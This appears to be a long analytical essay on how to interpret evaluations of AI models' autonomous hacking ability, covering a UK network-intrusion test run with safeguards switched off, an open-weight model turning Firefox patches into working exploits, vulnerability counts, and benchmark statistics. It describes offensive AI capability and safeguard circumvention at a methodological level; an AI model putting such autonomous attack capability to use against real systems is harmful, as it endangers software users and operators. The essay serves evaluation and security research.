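| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
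| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 0 | None | None |

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Counting that run as a failure would lower the model's pass@1 from 100% to 92%, so leaving it out makes little difference.

Twelve successes in a row are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can attack this network reliably. A model with a 78% chance of success per run would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time. But all the runs were on the same network, so this is one task with many attempts, whereas CVE-Bench has 40 tasks. A hundred more runs would give a better estimate of the model's reliability on Zero Energy, but no information about other networks.

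The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, describes the fastest of the twelve runs, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long. Thesis9 points out that the coverage that contrasted the five hours with AISI's five months of work compares passing a test with building one. All twelve runs would have failed under the two-hour limit that ExploitGym used.

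GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are easier to interpret than most zero scores in tests without an answer key, because the Astra models' success shows that there was a way in and Sol missed it. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

A single network allows only a coarse comparison between models. Both Astra models scored 100%, so the test distinguishes them only by time and cost. AISI also can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended range. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April.

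### How the test conditions affect the result

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result, as on ExploitGym, measures only capability. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get past the cyber safeguards. Neither OpenAI's tests nor AISI's measured how often a whole attack would succeed with safeguards on. The refusal rate alone doesn't show this, because an attack lasting many hours could fail at any refused step.

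Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding. This lack of monitoring probably helped the agents a great deal. AISI describes the agents' work as "original and experimental security research", in which they formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. On a monitored network, defenders would have had more than 15 hours to notice a failed experiment in a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run, and nearly two days in a typical GPT-6 Astra run.

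The error in the network's configuration also made the task easier, because it let the agents reach protected internal services from the start, without first taking over the company's outward-facing machines. They still had no login credentials, but AISI says they in effect started as an attacker who already had a foothold. The result is much better evidence about what the models can do once inside a network than about whether they can get in. Running the test more times couldn't fix this, because every run had the same head start.

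Real companies make configuration mistakes too, so the error doesn't make the test unrealistic, but it means AISI hasn't yet tested the network it designed. In the next version, AISI plans to run separate tests for agents that start outside the network and agents that start with an existing foothold, which should show how much the head start helped.

Zorz, citing AISI's technical report, says that AISI turned off a Windows feature that protects credentials because it didn't work well in the simulation, and that the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so some of the machines' flaws could have been public by then, although the agents had no internet access to look them up. An agent can also get through a network by combining weak settings, without exploiting a new flaw in any program.

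The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which could have made the agents' task harder by giving them fewer ways in, or easier by giving them less to search.

AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because better scaffolds, bigger budgets or human guidance might improve it. That is a reasonable description of the models' abilities in this environment, but 100% is not a minimum success rate against real companies, because defenders and safeguards could both lower it.

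AISI also says that the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both Astra models. By OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that threshold if it can either develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is fairly direct evidence of the ability to carry out novel attacks, apart from the missing defenders and the head start. It is much weaker evidence of the ability to develop exploits for many real systems, because it is one simulated network.

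### Firefox fixes that users didn't have yet

Firefox's security fixes are public for a while before users get them, a period called the patch gap. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI tested whether an agent could use this gap. Their agent ran GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download.

The test lies between the zero-day and one-day settings. The patches were in the public code, but according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla presents such fixes as ordinary improvements, without details of the flaw. The agent had to work out which changes were security fixes, choose a useful one and infer the original flaw. It had much more help than an agent that gets only the program, but less than one that gets a catalogue entry. For users, this is close to a zero-day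 because they have no update to install, but it isn't one for Mozilla, which has already written the fix.

For each Firefox release, the researchers gave GLM 5.3 that version of the browser, some simple tools and the information public on the release date. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, then left it to work alone for up to 48 hours. To succeed, it had to build a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything. This is a stricter test than ExploitBench, whose highest tier amounts to controlling one browser tab.

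GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The fastest success took 12 hours. Z.ai released the model in August, so most of the fixes were probably too recent to be in its training data.

Attacking each of the six Firefox releases cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, or about $17,000 per release. The $1,000 figure is the better estimate for an attacker who already has a working set-up, while the $17,000 figure includes the cost of developing one.

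Six successes out of six are also weaker evidence than six independent results would be. The releases were Firefox 156, 157 and 158 and one minor update to each, so they presumably share most of their code. All the attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's protections. According to the Russian news item *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), the model rediscovered this flaw in every case. If Mozilla had fixed it in September, all six attacks might have failed, unless the model had found a substitute. But finding the same flaw repeatedly is good evidence that the first discovery wasn't luck.

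That second flaw was a zero-day in the usual security sense, so the experiment tested more than the ability to read patches. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October.

The study's unit of success also differs from that of Anthropic's earlier patch-gap test, in which Claude Mythos Preview exploited 8 of 18 recently patched Firefox flaws. Anthropic chose the 18 patches, all from Firefox's JavaScript engine, and tested the exploits on a standalone copy of the engine instead of the full browser. GLM 5.3 could choose any unshipped fix and needed only one working exploit. If a release contained five patches picked at random from Anthropic's 18, the chance that Mythos Preview had exploited at least one of them would be 1 − C(10, 5) / C(18, 5), or 97%. This is the pass@5 formula with patches in place of attempts. A 44% success rate per patch could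 therefore correspond to a nearly perfect rate per release, though exploiting the full browser is harder.

The researchers also report that no provider's safeguards stopped them, whereas AISI had to arrange for safeguards to be off. GLM 5.3 was not among the strongest models available. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

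The researchers spent around another $100,000 on similar attacks on Google's Chrome, but these failed. They warn that a stronger model or better prompts might have succeeded. The failure is still useful to report because it shows that the method worked on only one of the two browsers.

### Counting flaws that nobody knew about

AI companies also run agents on current software and count the new flaws the agents find. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. It also reports that Claude found more than 500 in well-tested open-source software. Mozilla later credited Claude Mythos Preview with helping to find and fix 271 bugs in Firefox 150, of which it rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In November, OpenAI said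 that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found another 81 Firefox flaws, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

In academic research, Wang and colleagues also reported previously unknown flaws from their work on CyberGym. When an agent crashes a program through a flaw other than the intended one, that flaw is new if it also crashes the current version and nobody has reported it.

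Finds like these rule out memorisation, and they are in software that people use. But the number of flaws found doesn't show how many were missed. Finding 22 flaws in Firefox would be an excellent result if it had 25 in total, but a poor one if it had 2,500.

Even an impressive bug count gives little information about what an agent missed, but later searches can put a minimum on the total number of bugs. If all 271 bugs from Firefox 150 were already there when Opus 4.6 searched, and none was among the 22 it found, then it found at most 22 of 293, or 7.5%. The figure for high-severity flaws is almost the same, at 14 of 194. The percentage would be higher if some of the 271 bugs were in newer code, and lower if both searches missed other bugs. It also reflects a two-week search, not the most that Opus 4.6 could have found.

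Anthropic compares the 14 high-severity flaws with the number that Mozilla fixed in 2025, and puts them at "almost a fifth" of that total. The 14 weren't part of the 2025 total, so the comparison is about pace and doesn't mean that the agent found a fifth of that year's flaws.

OpenAI's figures for the Linux kernel can be misread in a similar way. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 known vulnerabilities and developed 948 working exploits for gaining higher privileges. Dividing 948 by 1,724 gives 55%, but this isn't a success rate because the 1,724 excludes every flaw that the model tried and failed to reproduce.

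Researchers may also leave out searches that found nothing. If a company runs an agent on 200 programs and finds flaws in ten, it can write an accurate and alarming post about those ten. A reader might then think the agent usually succeeds, when it found nothing in 95% of the programs.

### What would supply a denominator?

The simplest remedy is to report the total number of programs, runs, hours and dollars, including those that led nowhere. Readers can then calculate a yield, such as confirmed flaws per $1,000, although they still can't calculate the share of flaws found. An attacker choosing between methods would care more about the yield than the share. But the yield applies to a particular program at a particular time, and it should fall as maintainers fix the flaws that are easiest to find.

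Researchers should also report how many of the agent's claims were wrong. Suppose an agent sends the developers of the invented hotel booking system 100 reports, and 22 are real. The developers have to read the other 78 too, and a small team might reasonably stop reading. An agent that sends 25 reports, 22 of them real, is far more useful, even though it finds the same number of vulnerabilities.

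Someone other than the finder has to decide which reports are real, and the software's maintainers are usually in the best position to do so. Mozilla's severity ratings are therefore more convincing than the finder's own count would be. But a confirmed flaw may not be enough for an attack on its own. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that some of the reports assume the attacker has already taken over the isolated process that displays web pages, so the 271 bugs can't all be counted as separate ways into a computer.

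Maintainers can also judge quality. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla calls Mythos Preview "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers and says it has seen no bug that an elite human couldn't have found. Mozilla has read many bug reports, so its opinion deserves some weight. But that opinion is based largely on what the model found, so it can't show how often the model misses flaws that a person would have caught.

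Two independent searches of the same program would allow a rough estimate of how many flaws it has. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, from the overlap between two catches. If one agent finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and six are the same, the second agent found 30% of the first one's flaws. If it also found 30% of all flaws, the program has about 50 (15 / 0.3), so the first agent found 40% of them. The estimate will usually be too low, because both agents tend to find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap. Using two agents based on the same model would make this worse.

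### How much is a success rate worth?

Even without a success rate, a few confirmed examples are enough to show that an agent can find serious new flaws in a modern browser, and they are more convincing than any benchmark score would be. But showing that one model is twice as good as another, or that an agent would break into most programs of some kind, requires testing on a list of targets fixed in advance and counting the failures.

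Irregular's FrontierCyber tests use real systems, grouped by predicted difficulty, and a fixed list of 226 challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). The percentages depend on how many hard challenges Irregular included, so GPT-6 Astra's 38% isn't its chance of breaking into a typical system. But both models faced the same list, so comparing their scores is much more informative than comparing two companies' separate counts of new flaws.

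Epoch's Firefox study took another approach, targeting every release that was current during a set period. Researchers could extend this to many programs by naming them beforehand, giving the agent the same budget for each and publishing every result. At $1,000 per attempt, five attempts at each of 40 programs would cost $200,000, not including the work of building the test environments and having the maintainers check the agent's findings.

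## What a small, selected benchmark can say about real software

Even with every failure counted, a score on a fixed list of 40 programs would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and some well-known tests used far fewer programs. The 2024 team of GPT-4 agents scored 42% by exploiting six of 14 targets. With so few targets, luck could have raised or lowered the score considerably. The researchers also picked the targets by rules that set them apart from most software. Adding more tasks reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct this selection bias.

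### How much could be luck?

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) suggests treating the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger set of similar tasks. The score then estimates how often the agent would succeed across the whole set, and a 95% confidence interval indicates how far off that estimate might be. If researchers drew many benchmarks this way and calculated an interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

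Miller uses the textbook interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which needs a large sample. If an agent solves nothing, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as though failure were certain. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small benchmarks. Even with 100 tasks, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer tasks.

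Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also settles on Wilson for pass-or-fail scores. With z = 1.96, the formula is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Result | Tasks solved | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent team, first version of the paper | 8 of 15 | 53% | 30% to 75% |
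| Agent team, final version | 6 of 14 | 43% | 21% to 67% |
| Single agent without descriptions | 3 of 14 | 21% | 8% to 48% |
| Best CVE-Bench result in the abstract | 5 of 40 | 12.5% | 5% to 26% |

The agent team's true success rate on tasks like these could therefore be one in five or two in three. MetaGPT and the two scanners exploited none of the 14 targets, but that doesn't show that their true success rates are zero. A system with a true success rate of 19% would also score zero about 5% of the time, since 0.81^14 ≈ 0.05.

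For a score near 50%, a 95% margin of error of ±10 points requires about 96 independent tasks (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1²). Halving the margin requires four times as many.

### Six targets against three

The agent team exploited six targets and the single agent exploited three. If the two systems were equally good, the probability of a gap at least this large would be about 0.42 (the p-value from Fisher's exact test), so the gap could easily be luck. Bowyer and colleagues warn that Fisher's test is too conservative with small samples, but 0.42 is so far above the usual threshold of 0.05 that a less conservative test would be unlikely to change the conclusion.

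Both systems attacked the same 14 targets, so a paired test would be better. It ignores the targets where both systems succeeded or both failed, and checks whether one system won more of the rest than chance would plausibly explain. Zhu and colleagues don't give results for each target, so we don't know how many successes the two systems had in common. If the team also exploited all three of the single agent's targets, the team would win three to nil, with a p-value of 0.25. If they had no successes in common, it would win six to three, with a p-value of about 0.51. Neither difference is statistically significant. To reach significance, a system would have to win at least six to nil, as the team did against MetaGPT, for a p-value of about 0.03.

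Pairing makes a bigger difference on a larger benchmark. On CWE-bench, the defensive test with 250 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 198 tasks within four attempts and GPT-6 Astra solved 182. Comparing only the totals gives a p-value of about 0.12. But Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that Opus solved 33 tasks that Astra didn't, and Astra solved 17 that Opus didn't. A paired test on those 50 tasks gives a p-value of about 0.03, which is stronger evidence of a real difference and requires no new runs.

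Pairing two models' scores by task works because the same tasks tend to be easy or hard for different models. By Miller's formula, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference if the two models' scores vary equally across tasks and have a correlation of 0.5.

### Why 70 attempts are not 70 observations

The agent team succeeded in 13 of about 70 attempts, compared with three for the single agent. Fisher's test on those counts gives p of about 0.015, which would be convincing evidence that the team is better if the attempts were independent, but five attempts at the same target aren't. If the flaw is on a page that the agent can't find, it will probably fail all five times.

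Miller separates the uncertainty in a score into two parts. One comes from which tasks the builders happened to draw, and the other from the luck of each attempt. With n tasks and K attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

(variance between tasks + average variance within a task / K) / n

Extra attempts at each task reduce only the uncertainty that comes from variance within tasks. In Miller's example, where the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance within tasks is twice the variance between them. Five attempts at each of 14 tasks would then be as informative as one attempt at each of 30 different tasks. Even unlimited attempts at the same 14 tasks would be only as informative as one attempt at each of 42 different tasks.

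The same check applies to the team's results. Its 13 successes all came from six of the 14 targets. Depending on how they were spread over those six, the standard error of pass@1 is between 6.1 and 8.5 percentage points, compared with 4.6 if all the attempts were independent. The 70 attempts therefore give about as much information as 20 to 40 independent ones. Even these standard errors may be too low, because Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for grouped data also produces intervals that are too narrow when the sample is small.

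*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) is an extreme case, with 400 runs against a single target. Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at SQL injection in 92 of its 100 runs, which gives a narrow Wilson interval of 85% to 96%. This is a good estimate of how the model would do against the same target again, but it gives almost no information about other targets. Each run covered three services, and Gemini exploited all three in 85 runs and none in eight. Because results within a run were so closely related, counting them as 300 independent results would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

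The same problem arises when several flaws are in one application. An agent that can't log in will fail on all of them, and an agent that finds one easy way in may pass on all of them if the grader allows it. For m equally correlated tasks, the effective number of independent tasks is

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between results. Ten flaws in one application with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent tasks. Two of the 14 targets in the 2024 test are in the same content management system, and CVE-Bench's 40 flaws are in only 36 programs. Eleven of the 40 also involve WordPress, so a single skill could affect more than a quarter of the score. *APT-Agent* (2026) takes all seven of its targets from one practice machine that its makers deliberately left vulnerable.

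Evaluators often underestimate the standard error. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small, so the true ones are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, states that the correct standard error can be more than three times the usual one and attributes this to repeated attempts at the same item. The figure comes from Miller, but Miller's example is a reading test with many questions about each passage, which is closer to having several flaws in one application than to attempting the same flaw repeatedly.

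### Which flaws get into a benchmark

All these intervals are valid only if the builders drew tasks at random, which they didn't. The 14-target interval of 21% to 67% looks doubtful as a guide to web vulnerabilities in general. The same team design, run with GPT-4o, exploited at most five of CVE-Bench's 40 flaws, or 12.5%, which is below that interval. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The choice of targets could, but so could the change of model, the limit on rounds or the switch to automatic grading.

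In a talk on the CVE-Bench work by Zhu and colleagues, Daniel Kang, who leads the research group behind both tests, asked, "can AI actually find 60% of all vulnerabilities in the wild?" He said the answer depended on whether the benchmarks were representative. To avoid sampling bias, the group took critical flaws in open-source software from a set range of dates. Starting from every flaw published in a fixed period stops researchers from choosing the ones they prefer, but keeping only critical flaws in open-source software can still make the sample unrepresentative.

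The builders had to reproduce each flaw, and this filter has the most predictable effect. Flaws that need rare equipment, a complicated set-up or weeks of work are likely to drop out. These are probably harder for an agent too, so leaving them out should raise scores.

CVE-Bench's severity rule probably raises scores as well, at least once the agent has found the flaw. Zhu and colleagues note that a critical rating means a flaw is easy to exploit as well as damaging. For example, a flaw that only someone with an account can exploit gets a lower rating than the same flaw open to anyone. How severity affects the difficulty of finding a flaw is unknown. The 14-target test had a looser rule, and half of its flaws were rated medium.

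Every flaw in these two benchmarks had already been found and reported. Known flaws are presumably easier to find, on average, than unknown ones, so the scores should overstate how well an agent would find unknown flaws. There is also some bias in the other direction, because a benchmark of known flaws can't include those that people overlook but agents find easily. The 2026 searches of Firefox suggest that such flaws exist.

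The effect of using only open-source software is less clear. A model may have read a program's code and manual in training, even if the flaw became public only afterward. That would make the task easier than attacking a bank's private software. On the other hand, outsiders can inspect open-source code and report its flaws. Private software gets less scrutiny, so its flaws may be easier to find.

A score from web applications alone could overestimate or underestimate how well an agent would do on software in general. Web flaws fall into a few well-documented classes, and a website responds immediately to each attempt, both of which help an agent. But an agent that is better at analysing C code than at using websites would look weaker than it is. Web benchmarks also mostly leave out memory corruption, which is common among the zero-days that attackers use.

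CVE-Bench's flaws come from a window of about six weeks, and those in the 14-target test come from about sixteen weeks. A short window has no obvious bias, but it makes the sample less varied if a researcher works through a family of similar products and reports many flaws at once. We also can't tell from such a sample whether flaws published in another season or year would be harder.

The filters whose effects are reasonably predictable tend to raise the score, but nobody has measured by how much. The bias also depends on which vulnerabilities the score is meant to represent. Criminals also prefer severe, easily exploited flaws in common software, so CVE-Bench may represent their likely targets better than it represents all vulnerabilities.

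### Targets with nothing to find

Since every target in these benchmarks has a known flaw, the scores don't include the cost of attacking software that the agent can't break into. If only one website in 20 had a flaw of the kind the agent can exploit, and attempts on the other 19 cost the same, the 2024 team's $24.40 per success would become about $490. The real figure could be higher, because an agent that finds nothing may use up its whole budget.

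A company that uses an agent to check its own software also has to deal with false alarms. Suppose it has 1,000 components, 50 of which contain a serious flaw. The agent correctly reports a flaw in 80% of the vulnerable components and wrongly reports one in 10% of the sound ones. The company receives 40 correct reports and 95 false alarms, so only about 30% of the reports are right. On a benchmark where every component was vulnerable, the same agent would score 80%, and its false-alarm rate on sound components would not be measured.

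False alarms matter less when the agent has to produce a working exploit, because someone can run the exploit to check it. But agents that only report flaws also need to be tested on software without flaws. A test could include patched versions of the same programs, although its builders could only be sure that the known flaw was gone.

### Three claims that sound alike

The claim that the agent team in the 2024 test exploited six of these 14 flaws within five attempts depends on little more than reliable grading and an accurate count of attempts. It doesn't require a random sample, because it is only about those 14 flaws. More attempts would improve the estimate of pass@1 on them but add little information about other flaws.

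To claim that the team could exploit about 40% of similar flaws, researchers would have to define "similar" and draw tasks at random from the flaws that fit the definition, or at least show that their choice of tasks had little to do with difficulty. They would also need enough independent tasks. The 21% to 67% interval applies to this claim, and only if the sampling was fair.

The benchmark can't support the claim that about 40% of websites are at risk, because it doesn't measure how many sites run vulnerable software, how many of those expose the flaw to attackers, or how often defences stop an attack.

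Suppose 1,000 hotels use the invented booking system, 300 of them still have the vulnerable version, and 100 of those let outsiders reach the page with the flaw. If the agent has a 40% chance of developing an exploit, the expected number of hotels it could break into is 40, or 4% of the total. But all 100 exposed hotels have the same flaw, so an exploit that works on one will probably work on all of them. The likely outcomes are therefore 100 break-ins or none, with 40 as the average.

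The share of systems at risk can also be higher than the benchmark score. If a company runs ten programs, each with a different flaw that the agent has a 13% chance of exploiting, the chance that at least one attack works is 1 − 0.87^10, or 75%, assuming the results are independent.

Researchers sometimes treat benchmark scores as success rates for real vulnerabilities in general. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) concludes from several benchmarks that current agents exploit fewer than 15% of real vulnerabilities, even when given a description. The vulnerabilities in those benchmarks are real, but they aren't a representative sample. The conclusion was also out of date when the survey came out in July, because OpenAI had reported 90% on CVE-Bench in February. Even if faulty graders inflated OpenAI's result, it is hard to reconcile with a limit of 15%.

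### Three hundred servers, thirty flaws

A larger test from June 2026 seems to solve the problem of sample size. In *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the addresses of 300 servers and no information about the software. To succeed, an agent had to gain control of a command line on the server. The models had three attempts at each server, limited to around 40 minutes or 40 steps, and one success was enough. They broke into 10.7% to 69.3% of the servers, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best.

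The 300 servers contain only 30 different flaws, in 25 services, because Luo and colleagues put each flaw on ten servers. Five of the ten had one other service, which they assumed to be secure because it had no publicly known exploitable flaw, and five had three such services. They calculated confidence intervals as though the servers were independent. MiniMax M2.1 broke into 27.3% of the 150 simpler servers, and they give an interval of 20.8% to 35.0%, which is exactly the Wilson interval for 150 independent tasks. If a model either always or never succeeded against a given flaw, there would effectively be only 30 tasks, and the interval would be about 15% to 45%.

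The right interval is somewhere between these extremes, probably closer to the wider one. Luo and colleagues attribute 46% of failures to the limits of the tools they supplied. For example, the agents had Metasploit, a toolkit with ready-made exploits for many known flaws, but it had no exploit for one of the 30 flaws. An agent that relies on the toolkit would tend to fail on all ten servers with that flaw.

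The ready-made exploits also change what the test measures. In one case, Gemini exploited a flaw published after its knowledge cutoff, which the researchers describe as unknown to the model. But Metasploit already contained an exploit for it, so Gemini had to recognise the software, find the exploit and set it up correctly. This is a realistic way to attack an unpatched server, but weak evidence that a model can find a new flaw.

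The extra services make the test more realistic, since an agent has to work out which service is worth attacking, but their number had little effect. Averaged over the models, the success rate was 38.9% with one secure service and 36.2% with three. Luo and colleagues describe the simpler servers' rate as 7.3% higher, which is a relative difference; the absolute difference is 2.7 percentage points. Many agents wasted attempts on secure services, but this and various minor problems together caused only 12% of failures. Every server had a flaw, so the test doesn't show when an agent would give up on a server without one, or what that would cost.

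Luo and colleagues chose the secure services more systematically than the flaws. They drew the services at random from the 14 applications that an internet scan found to be most common. For the flaws, they started with every catalogue entry from 2015 to 2025 and kept those in free and open-source software that they could reproduce and that let an attacker run code. Far more than 30 published flaws must meet the criteria other than reproducibility, so the result depends heavily on which ones the researchers were able to reproduce or chose to. The 69.3% is therefore not an estimate of the share of real servers that Gemini could break into. They also note that real networks often have active defences and decoy systems, which could change the success rates.

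### Sampling and weighting

The most direct remedy is to define a population, such as all web vulnerabilities published in 2026, and draw tasks from it at random. CVE-Bench took 5 to 24 hours of work per flaw. At that rate, building the 96 tasks needed for a ±10-point margin of error would take about 480 to 2,300 hours.

Random sampling doesn't remove the problem of flaws that the builders can't reproduce, but it can show how serious the problem is. Suppose they draw 100 flaws, reproduce 40, and the agent exploits 20 of the 40. Reporting 50% would assume that the agent would do equally well on the other 60. Its true score on the full sample could be anywhere from 20%, if it could exploit none of the 60, to 80%, if it could exploit them all. That range is too wide to be very useful, but it is more honest than a precise figure based only on the 40 flaws the builders reproduced. They could narrow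 it by spending extra time trying to reproduce a random selection of the 60.

Even a perfect sample of published flaws would exclude the unpublished ones, which are the ones that matter in a zero-day attack. Searches of current software are the best evidence about unpublished flaws, although they usually report the number found without a total to compare it with.

An easier remedy is to reweight the tasks a benchmark already has. CVE-Bench contains 12 content management systems but only two online shops and one mail server. If online shops made up 30% of the systems a reader cared about, the two shop tasks could count for 30% of the score and the other 38 for 70%. One extra success on a shop would then raise the score by 15 points instead of 2.5, and the 40 tasks would be only as informative as about 17 equally weighted ones. Weighting also can't make up for software that the benchmark leaves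 out, so reweighting a set of open-source programs provides no evidence about private ones.

### Held-out and refreshed tasks

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues published 100 of CWE-bench's tasks and kept 150 private. The flaws inserted for the private tasks have no published fix that a model could have memorised. On every task, the grader rejects the known fix for the project's original vulnerability.

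The 11 agents' pass@1 scores on the public and private tasks differed by 2.7 points on average. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.2% on the public set and 67.0% on the private set, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 67.8% and 63.2%. With sets of this size, chance alone could easily produce a gap of four or five points. The public tasks were also new, so the models probably hadn't seen them in training. The small average gap is most useful as a baseline. If future models do much better on the public tasks than on the private tasks, contamination will be a likely explanation.

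Outsiders can't check private tasks for errors. The audit of CVE-Bench found serious grading faults in a benchmark that an expert had checked before release, and similar faults in a private benchmark could go unnoticed for years. Keeping tasks private also doesn't make the selection more representative. Inserted flaws may be easier or harder to find than those programmers introduce by accident.

Regularly replacing tasks is another way to limit memorisation. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* describes a study that compared the same agent on an old set of hacking puzzles and in live competitions. The study found 71 cases in which agents recalled an answer from training instead of solving the puzzle.

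New tasks are also necessary when the old ones become too easy for models. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index, which found that tests meant to stay difficult for years "are saturated in months". David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that its agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and that his team considered the tests useless by late 2025. Slater has a commercial interest in how capable these agents appear. His claim is right about many older tests but too broad for 2026, since GPT-6 Astra scored only 42.4% on ExploitGym in September. Even a new test can be too easy, and *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that this was true of the institute's Zero Energy network.

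A benchmark can't distinguish the best models once their scores approach 100%. An agent that solves all 40 tasks has a Wilson interval of 91% to 100%, and one that solves 39 is statistically indistinguishable from it. Replacing the tasks leaves some room for scores to rise, but a lower score could then mean either a weaker model or harder tasks. Evaluators can tell which by also running an older model on the new tasks, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol alongside GPT-6 Astra on recent V8 flaws.

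Publishing the result of every attempt at every task takes little extra work. It lets readers run paired tests, account for vulnerabilities that come from the same program, apply their own weights, and recalculate the score if a task turns out to be faulty. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues released all 4,400 attempts on their public tasks, four by each of 11 agents on each of 100 tasks. Where vulnerabilities are too sensitive to name, researchers could publish the same results with codes in place of the task and application names.
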